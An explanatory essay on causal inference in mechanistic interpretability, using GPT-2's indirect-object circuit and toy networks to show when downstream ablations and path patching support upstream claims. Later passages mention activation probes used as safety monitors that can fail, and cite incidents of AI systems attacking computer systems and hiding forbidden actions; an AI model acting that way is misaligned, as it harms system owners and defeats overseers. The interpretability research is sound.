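# When do ablation and activation patching of downstream components support claims about upstream causes?

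## The network as a causal graph and the experiments done on it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Its researchers work mostly by intervention, changing what one part of the network has computed, letting the rest of the computation run, and comparing the output with that of an untouched run. Often they change a late part of the computation but want to draw a conclusion about an earlier one, for instance that an early component detected a repeated word and that this detection caused the answer. Whether the experiment supports that conclusion is a causal question, and neural networks are unusually well suited to causal questions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a network's computation graph, which records what feeds into what, is already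 a complete causal graph of how the input becomes the output. Interpretability researchers therefore don't have to infer the causal links, as epidemiologists do, but there are far too many links to read.

### A transformer's forward pass as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. One run from text to logits is called a forward pass. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the examples below, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

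The usual way of drawing this as a graph comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every component computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, h₁ to h₁₂ are the heads and m is the MLP, then (leaving aside a rescaling step before each computation) the layer does this:

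x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Every attention head and MLP adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. At the end of the forward pass, the stream is the sum of the original encoding and these additions, and a final matrix turns that sum into logits.

An MLP works on one token position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the position where it adds its output, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and a position's key determines how much attention the head gives that position. The head's output is the sum of the values, weighted by attention and passed through one more matrix. An earlier component can therefore affect a head through its queries, keys or values. Changing the queries or keys alters which positions the head attends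 to, and changing the values alters the information it moves.

Each node in the graph is one of these components at a particular token position, and an edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first enters the input of the second. If the network computes one component before another in the forward pass and the first can affect the second, the first is upstream and the second is downstream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none is upstream of another. Attention in GPT-2 reads only from the current and earlier positions, so a component at the tenth token cannot affect anything at the ninth, however early its layer.

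Transformers are awkward for causal reasoning because the residual stream carries every signal past every component. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's output matrix by any later layer's input matrix gives the weights of a direct link between them. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it. The shortest route runs from a token's embedding to the logits without passing through any layer. Even at a single token position, with all the heads in a layer counted as one node, GPT-2 small has 24 nodes in sequence. A route can pass through or skip each one, so there are 2²⁴ routes, or nearly 17 million.

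Bottlenecks, meaning components or sets of components through which every route from an upstream component to the output passes, are rare. The whole residual stream between two layers, taken at all positions together, is a bottleneck, but a single head hardly ever is. Some attention head must carry a signal from one token to a later one, but a head in layer 3 (counting from 0) has 96 heads in the layers after it, and the wiring alone is not enough to tell which of them read its signal.

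### Ablation

The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave to GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the correct next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the right answer is the name that has not yet appeared in that clause.

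Ablating a component means removing its contribution and letting everything downstream recompute. The missing output needs a substitute, and researchers commonly use one of three. For example, a head that responds to repeated names might output 6 on a sentence that repeats a name and 4 on one that does not (these numbers are invented, and a real output is a vector).

Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This is simple, but the head never produces 0, and later components may depend on a background level of 4 or more. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected that this kind of dependence was the reason.

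Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. The head's average output over IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, is 6, so replacing its output with that average changes nothing on an IOI sentence. Its average over sentences with three different names is 4, and using that average removes the information that a name occurred twice. Wang and colleagues averaged over the second kind of sentence for this reason, and did so separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical role of each position the same.

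Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. Here the replacement is 4 or 6, depending on the draw, and researchers average the effect over many draws. Unlike a zero or a mean, the replacement is always a value the head computes on some text.

All three ablations detect any way in which a component affects the output, including uninteresting ones. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may well lower a model's preference for "is" over "are" after "the dog", but the neuron reveals nothing general about how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

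### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. It replaces a component's output on one input with its output on a second input, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the outputs of its components. Next, the model processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again with one component's output replaced by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

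The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with the Colosseum sentence. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence finds components that detect the language, and may entirely miss those that recall the fact, because both runs use them in the same way.

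Patching can go in either direction. Suppose the clean prompt is the IOI sentence above and the corrupted prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.

- In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and patches in a value from the corrupted run. If "Mary" loses ground, the model needed the clean value at that component to keep its answer.
- In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and patches in a value from the clean run. If "Mary" comes back, the clean value at that component was enough to restore the answer.

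Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric and can give different results for the same component. They also treat noising and resample ablation as one technique, but the two are worth distinguishing because noising takes its values from a matched prompt, while resample ablation can take them from any unrelated prompt.

Researchers usually measure the result as a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject, and it is the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. Since probabilities are exponential in logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Subtracting the logits cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. The measure also suits the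 graph because the final stream is a sum, and each component's addition to it changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The same addition can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

To compare patches, Zhang and Nanda rescale the measure:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after a denoising patch. The patch has restored 3 of the 6 points lost to corruption, so its score is one half. Such a score holds only for a particular set-up, because results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

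### The circuit for indirect object identification

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the IOI task. It finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Five classes of head make up the main chain. The table lists them by layer and head number, grouped as in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

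| Class | Heads | Adds its output at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | which word came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | the same, found with the help of the previous-token heads |
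| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | the second "John" | a signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | "Mary" | the name itself, to the output |

The duplicate-token and induction heads do the same job by different means, and both feed the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject). The S-inhibition heads read the signal at the second "John" and move it to the last token, where it enters the queries of the name movers. The name movers copy whatever they attend to, which could be either name without this signal but is mostly "Mary" with it.

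Wang and colleagues traced the chain backwards using path patching, a variant of activation patching that lets a change travel only along a chosen route. They began with the heads that act directly on the logits, then looked for the heads that act on those, and so on towards the input. For corrupted prompts, they kept the sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These prompts are still grammatical, but no name repeats and no single answer is right.

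Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads, in the middle of the chain, carry information about which name to avoid or which position. They built sentences in which one kind of information pointed the wrong way while the other did not, and patched the S-inhibition outputs from those sentences into ordinary runs. Both kinds affected the logit difference, which was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each term is 1 if the information is intact and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads upstream. Patching those heads with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, whereas changing the repeated name but not its positions had less than 8% of that effect.

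Later work supports the layout. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" to "Mary" and then restored only the values of the S-inhibition heads, which raised the rescaled logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) supports the middle of the chain with a different method, breaking the heads' weights into smaller parts. In head 8.6, two of the most important parts respond strongly to a "duplicate name" part of head 3.0 and a "name induction" part of head 5.5.

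The drawing is incomplete. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs while tracing the circuit. In preliminary tests, the model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. An arrow between two heads in this circuit may therefore represent an effect that passes through MLPs nobody has examined. The circuit also has heads outside the main chain, including two that make the right answer less likely.

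An attention head can affect other heads only if they are in later layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports an experiment on name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and sorts the other heads of the circuit by this rule. The intervention can affect heads in layers 10 and 11, but not heads in layer 8 or earlier or the other heads in layer 9, which run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9.

### What a late experiment leaves open

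Suppose a researcher disables the name movers and the model loses the answer. This case is hypothetical, because in the real GPT-2 small backup heads take over and the logit difference falls by only 5%. In the hypothetical case, the name movers evidently matter, but what has the researcher learned about the duplicate-token heads?

The ablation in layers 9 and 10 could not change head 3.0's output on that prompt, because layer 3 runs earlier. The experiment therefore never varied the supposed cause. Something upstream does steer the name movers' attention to "Mary", and the duplicate-token heads might supply that signal. But the ablation would have had the same result if the duplicate-token heads contributed nothing on this prompt and the induction heads supplied the whole signal.

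Wang and colleagues patched the earlier heads as well as the name movers. Researchers disagree about what would justify inferring the role of the earlier heads from experiments on the name movers. On the strictest view, only an intervention on the duplicate-token heads themselves can show that they are a cause. A more permissive view allows researchers to intervene in two places and trace the early component's effect through a mediator, a component that carries the effect of an earlier change to the output. On a third view, researchers should test the explanation as a whole by checking whether a simple causal model of the task predicts the network's behavior under every matching intervention.

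*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that ablation and patching support claims about the average effect of those edits on a chosen metric over a set of prompts. Researchers who report that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour claim more than this. *Position* (2026), which calls on interpretability researchers to disclose their assumptions, lists three assumptions behind patching claims: the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric reflects the property of interest.

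Mueller and colleagues consider a model that refuses a request. It may have refused because it represented the request as toxic, or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. The first mechanism is much more likely to generalize to new requests. The two mechanisms differ upstream, so disabling a late component that produces the refusal would stop it in either case and would not show which mechanism was responsible.

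The layers where a model recalls a fact are not always the best layers to edit when changing that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers where causal tracing, a form of denoising, locates the recall of a fact with the layers where editing that fact works best. The two profiles nearly coincided in one model, LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in another model, Dream, where tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers but edits kept working well beyond them. Two other ways of locating the recall agreed with the tracing results in Dream, so the low correlation was not a fault of the tracing method.

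The same problem is more urgent in monitoring. Developers now use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, as safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detect high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. But a probe may track a by-product of whatever causes the behavior. Joshi and colleagues note that an activation can predict refusal accurately because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that drives both the activation and the refusal. A monitor built on that activation could fail as soon as the activation and the refusal stop occurring together.

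Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards catching unwanted behaviour as it happens and finding its root causes, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The incidents the team is investigating include attacks by AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on finding which features of the context drove the model's decision, and the context enters the network at the first layer.

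## The strict view: only intervening on the upstream component shows that it is a cause

The strict view comes from interventionism, a theory of causation on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. On this theory, to say that the duplicate-token heads cause GPT-2 small to answer "Mary" is to predict what would happen if somebody changed those heads, and disabling the name movers does not test that prediction.

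The prediction matters because people want to act on explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a good mechanistic explanation shows how one might change or control the behaviour. If an explanation names the wrong upstream component, editing that component will not change the behaviour.

### What counts as an intervention

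The most widely used definition of an intervention is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes. A causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and an error term for everything left out. Intervening on a variable M means replacing its equation with a fixed value, such as M = 0, and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(M = 0). On a graph, the intervention removes every arrow into M and keeps the arrows out of it.

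A network's forward pass is already a list of equations with no error terms, so researchers can carry out the do-operation in a line or two of code. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablations, treats ablation as a do-operation.

Ablating M therefore stops its usual causes from affecting it, so the result concerns M and what comes after it. Millière and Buckner likewise note in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that if X causes Y, intervening on Y does not change X.

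Pearl's definition takes for granted that the change is surgical. The philosopher James Woodward asks what makes it so, and always defines an intervention on a target with respect to a particular outcome. His conditions are roughly these:

1. The intervention alone fixes the target's value.
2. The intervention does not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the target.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the target.
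4. The intervention leaves the outcome's other causes as they were, except those that lie between the target and the outcome.

The encyclopedia illustrates the second condition with an ineffective drug. Patients who take it recover faster, but only through the placebo effect. The experimenter speeds their recovery by giving them the drug, but not through any action of the drug itself.

### Three networks that experiments on M cannot tell apart

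Suppose a network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1, and gives an output Y that simply copies a late component M. A researcher suspects that an earlier component, A, is the cause of Y. The network could have any of these structures:

- In network 1, A = X and M = A. The input reaches M through A.
- In network 2, A = X but M = X. A skip connection carries the input past A, much as the residual stream does in a transformer, and nothing reads A.
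- In network 3, A = X, B = X and M = (A or B), so M is 1 if either component is 1.

The table gives the value of Y in each experiment.

| Experiment | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, M set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, M set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

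Setting M to 0 when X = 1 is a zero ablation and also a noising patch, because M is 0 in the run on X = 0. Setting M to 1 when X = 0 is a denoising patch. All three networks respond identically to both interventions.

More experiments on M would not help. Adding an unconnected B to networks 1 and 2 would leave the three networks differing only in the equation for M. The best argument for the strict view is that intervening on M removes this equation, the one part of the network that the researcher wanted to know about.

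Recording A doesn't help either, since A equals X in every network. In network 2, a probe trained on A would predict Y perfectly because A and Y are both effects of X, but changing A would not change Y. The encyclopedia uses the same structure to explain why observing a value differs from setting it. Two effects of a common cause are correlated, but the correlation disappears once somebody sets one of them.

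Setting A to 0 when X = 1 changes Y only in network 1. It has no effect in network 2 because A is idle. It has no effect in network 3 because B is still 1, but A is not idle there, since A alone decides the value of M when B is 0. In the last row of the table, X and B are both 0, and setting A to 1 turns the output on. Two experiments on A are therefore enough to tell the three networks apart, which no number of experiments on M could do.

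When causes combine nonlinearly, as in network 3, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. The interventionist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances. Raising A from 0 to 1 has an effect of 1 when B is 0 and no effect when B is 1. Similarly, Millière and Buckner count X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed. On the strict view, then, a clean upstream intervention that changes the output shows that the component is a cause, but one that changes nothing leaves the question open, because a different intervention might still change the output.

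*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number of components from two up, there are networks in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. The results differ because a patch's effect depends on how much the component's output differs between two inputs, while an ablation's effect depends on how large the output is on one input. In one of these networks, each ablation moves the decision by 1/2, but flipping it takes a change of 1. Trained networks also have this kind of redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

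Most real components probably fall between those in network 1 and network 2, carrying part of a signal while the rest bypasses them. An example in the encyclopedia has this form. With numbers filled in and the error terms left out, A = 3X, and M is either X + 2A or 7X. Both equations give the same M for every X, so when X = 1, M is 7 under either one. If a researcher keeps X at 1 and sets A to 0, M falls to 1 under the first equation and stays at 7 under the second. The experiment on A thus shows both whether A matters and how much of the signal it carried, which is 6 out of 7 under the first equation.

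Only experiments on A can settle the matter, unless researchers can read the equation for M. If they can see that M = A, they already know what an intervention on A would do. In a transformer, though, there are usually too many routes for them to work out the answer this way.

### What an experiment on M does show

An experiment on M alone still supports some conclusions, and they hold whichever of the three networks is the real one.

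- If setting M changes Y, then M matters, at least for the inputs and replacement values the researcher tried.
- If the replacement value comes from another input, the difference between the two inputs can reach the output through M. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a patch as measuring the effect of the information in an activation that relates to this difference. Something must have carried the difference to M, but it could have been A, B or the skip connection. A zero ablation doesn't support even this much, because there may be no input on which M is 0.
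- If setting M changes nothing, that is some evidence against every route through M, including any that start at A. The evidence is weak if another component can do M's job, or if the replacement was close to the original value. It has no bearing on routes that go around M.

Patching M can also help rule out upstream components if the researcher has recorded their outputs. A component whose output is exactly the same on both prompts cannot have carried the difference between the prompts.

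The IOI task illustrates both the use and the limits of this rule. The usual clean prompt and the corrupted version, in which the second "John" becomes "Mary", are identical up to that name. Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so before the changed name, every component has the same output in both prompts. The previous-token heads add their output just after the first "John", before the prompts differ, so they cannot have carried the difference to the name movers.

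The previous-token heads are still part of the circuit, because they help the induction heads find the repeated name. Patching them between these two prompts would have no effect, since it would replace each output with an identical one. The strict view therefore requires intervening on the right component with a replacement that differs from the original output in the respect that matters.

### Whether real ablations are clean interventions

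Pearl's do-operation is an idealisation, and Woodward's conditions give a way of checking how close an actual ablation comes to it.

Overwriting a component's output satisfies the first condition, since nothing else then determines the value. Steering does not, because it adds a vector to the activation, and the component's usual causes still contribute to the sum. The third condition holds when the replacement comes from outside the run, such as a zero, a mean or a value from another prompt. It fails if the researcher computes the replacement from the run in progress, for example by cleaning up the component's own output, because the upstream components that shaped the replacement can also affect the final answer by other routes.

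Side effects are harder to exclude, and normalisation is a likely source of them. Before a head or MLP in GPT-2 reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. As a simplified example, suppose that one head adds a vector of length 4 to the stream, and that everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so after the stream is rescaled to length 1, the other contributions have length 0.6. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, the total length falls to 3, and after rescaling the other contributions have length 1. The next component therefore reads them as two thirds stronger, although the researcher changed only the head's output.

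Whether this breaks Woodward's conditions depends on what the target is. If the target is the head's whole output vector, including its length, the rescaling is one of the target's effects. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the information the head carries, such as that a name is repeated. In that case the change in length resembles the placebo effect, because it affects the output by a route that bypasses the information. A replacement vector of length 4, also at right angles to the rest, would leave the scale at 5 and avoid the problem.

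Joshi and colleagues warn more generally that patching and steering also change how the rest of the network processes the variable, so the measured effect may partly reflect where the patch came from, how the researcher inserted it, or how strong it was.

The choice of replacement therefore matters too. *The Hydra Effect* notes that resample ablation lets researchers choose which inputs the replacement values come from, and so control for properties that might otherwise confound the result.

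These problems affect upstream interventions at least as much as downstream ones. Zeroing head 3.0 changes the scale of the residual stream for every later component at that token, so it can cause more side effects than zeroing a name mover in layer 9. Researchers who follow the strict view know which component to change, but they still have to show that they changed only what they meant to.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

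Joshi and colleagues turn this view into a rule for reading interpretability papers. Pearl's causal ladder sorts causal questions into three rungs, and they argue that evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
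| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work the same way on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

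On the strict view, the same rule applies to name mover head 9.6 in the IOI task. Even if patching this head changes the answer, that doesn't make it the IOI mechanism, because other routes may do the same job.

Checking which rung the evidence is on is not enough to expose the mistake of inferring an upstream cause from a downstream ablation. Ablating M is an intervention, just as ablating A is, so the evidence is on the right rung even though it is about the wrong variable. A second requirement in the same paper does expose the mistake. Researchers should state exactly which quantity their claim is about, then check whether rival explanations would fit the same data but give that quantity a different value. For a claim about A, the quantity is the output when researchers set A. Networks 1 and 2 give the same results in every experiment on M but have different values for that quantity.

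The counterfactual rung seems too demanding for claims about components. Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers mostly cannot verify what a model would have done on the same prompt under a different intervention. This is an obstacle in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that neural networks are deterministic functions and that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible, so a researcher can run the same prompt again with one component changed. The obstacle returns for claims about a concept such as toxicity, because researchers must first decide which activations would count as the same prompt without the toxicity.

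In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 54% of the claims used language that could imply more than the method can show. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". The figure averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery. The overall figure drops to 47% if one excuses wording that may only be convention.

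These numbers are rough. A language model did the initial labelling, and seven models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The study also measured how claims were worded, not whether they were correct, and it would have missed the upstream mistake. If a paper ablated a name mover and concluded that head 3.0 "causally affects" the answer, the study would have counted the claim as matching its method, because both are on the intervention rung.

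### What intervening upstream costs and what it leaves open

The strict view would be impractical in many sciences. A geologist, for example, cannot change the climate of the Permian and has to infer earlier causes from later traces. Interpretability researchers don't have this limitation because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, they can intervene on a network at any point and with arbitrary precision. Researchers who make a claim about head 3.0 could therefore have tested it by patching head 3.0.

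Intervening on upstream components can also reveal causes that researchers miss when they look only at the final output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) re-examines a previously identified circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a layer 3 attention feature (a pattern of activation extracted by a separate tool) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it.

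Mueller repeated the search, but measured effects on the layer 3 feature instead of on the model's answer. This search found the missing causes, which were features that detected particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in any order in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. The new circuit also showed that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, rather than to ordered lists in general. Woodward's definition allows measuring effects on the feature, since the outcome of an intervention can be any later variable, including M.

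However, intervening on an upstream component does not show how its effect reaches the output. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, explains that changing a component gives its total effect, which combines its direct effect with any effects that pass through other components. If patching head 3.0 makes "Mary" less likely, then head 3.0 is a cause of the answer, but its effect might pass through the S-inhibition heads or bypass them.

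Patching each component separately and finding that both matter also doesn't show that one acts through the other. Suppose that A = X, M = X, and Y is 1 only if A and M are both 1. When X = 1, setting either A or M to 0 changes Y to 0. Both components pass the strict test, but A has no effect on M. A researcher has to intervene on both in the same experiment to learn whether A acts through M.

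## Tracing an upstream cause by intervening in two places

Researchers who trace circuits accept that disabling a downstream component M shows nothing, by itself, about an upstream component A. They argue that it becomes evidence about A when the same experiment also changes A. Changing A shows whether A affects the output, and controlling M shows whether that effect passes through M.

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for separating the routes by which a treatment works. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and explained it with an example of Pearl's. A drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The direct effect is the drug's effect on the disease when patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken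 without the drug. The indirect effect is the effect on the disease when patients don't take the drug but take the aspirin that it would have led them to take.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find the direct effect of this edit, which doesn't pass through a given component, they changed the word but kept the component's output from the "nurse" prompt. To find the indirect effect through that component, they kept "nurse" but gave the component its output from the "man" prompt, which is activation patching. On a related task about whom a pronoun refers to, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them.

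The upstream cause in these experiments is the input text. To make claims about the inside of the network, researchers instead treat an internal component, A, as the upstream cause.

### Blocking

The simpler design has three steps.

1. Run the clean prompt and store M's output.
2. Run it again with A changed, let everything downstream recompute, and record how far the answer moves.
3. Repeat step 2, but hold M at its stored clean value.

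If the answer changes less in step 3 than in step 2, the difference depended on M responding to A. Holding M fixed blocks every route from A that passes through M, including those that reach M through other components, but leaves routes around M open.

Blocking can distinguish two networks that the strict test on A cannot. In network 1 above, M copies A and Y copies M. When X = 1, setting A to 0 turns Y off, but Y stays on if the researcher also holds M at 1, so the whole effect of A passes through M. In the network at the end of the last section, A and M both copy X, and Y is 1 only if both A and M are 1. When X = 1, setting A to 0 turns Y off even if the researcher holds M at 1, so none of the effect passes through M.

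The researcher has to hold M at its clean value rather than ablate it. In that last network, setting M to 0 turns Y off whatever A does, so a researcher who then changes A and sees no effect on Y could wrongly conclude that A acts through M.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) contains an early use of blocking on a language model. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name. Across 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the clean residual stream only at layer 15 of the name's last token recovered 8.7 points.

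They then repeated the restorations with the MLPs at that token frozen. The frozen values came from the corrupted run because denoising experiments start from that run. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing the attention modules produced no such pattern. The early states therefore seem to affect the answer through MLPs in the middle layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar result for another model, GPT-J, where again only freezing the MLPs greatly reduced the effect of restoring early states.

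A positive result still needs a control, because M may pass on changes from almost anything upstream. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They identified "reader" heads, which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and "writer" heads, which have a strong effect on the answer but usually attend elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2b they tested whether the readers act through the writers. The writers passed on the readers' effect, but they also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers, so the route is not specific to the readers.

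### Path patching

Blocking closes the route through M and measures what is left. Path patching does the opposite, letting a change in A reach only M and measuring what follows. Wang and colleagues call A the sender and M the receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of one or more heads, or the final state of the residual stream. The method takes four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
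2. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLPs and the rescaling steps recompute. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver with the saved value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual. Measure the logit difference.

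The freeze in the third pass stops the change from reaching the receiver through another head, but not through an MLP. A large effect therefore shows that the sender influences the receiver through the residual stream, perhaps via MLPs, but without any other head in between.

In the fourth pass, the sender has its clean output again, so routes from the sender that avoid the receiver contribute nothing. The receiver's own influence can spread by any route, including through later heads. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, Wang and colleagues use the final residual stream as the receiver, which has no heads after it.

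Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that give the same results when components A and B are patched separately with ordinary activation patching. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching from A to the output distinguishes them, because A has a direct effect only in the second case.

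### Walking back through the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit by repeating this procedure, each time using the heads they had just found as the new receivers. They averaged every measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

They started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head at the last token as the sender. Only a few heads had a large effect. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while corrupting 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name movers, and their average attention to the indirect object was 0.59. To check that they copy names, the researchers passed each name's representation through a head's output weights. The name was among the top five promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

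Wang and colleagues next took the name movers' queries as the receivers. They left out the values, which seemed only to copy the input, and the keys at "Mary", because that name comes too early for its keys to carry much information about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), called the S-inhibition heads, had a marked effect through the queries. When they patched all four along this path at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which disabling the name movers could not have shown.

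S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the next step was to look for heads that affect their values at that position. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 stood out. Using the S-inhibition heads' keys as the receiver instead added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 to the circuit. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 appear to have opposite effects through the keys and through the values, so an ordinary patch of head 3.0 would have mixed the two effects.

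The last step used the induction heads' keys at the token just after the first "John", which those heads attend to, and found the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. This step could find them because the corrupted prompts replace all three names, not only the second "John".

Each step measures an effect on the final answer while everything after the receiver can change. For example, the third step shows that head 3.0 affects the answer through the S-inhibition heads' values. The claim that head 3.0 acts through the S-inhibition heads and then the name movers combines this result with the previous step's, and also assumes that links found separately form a chain.

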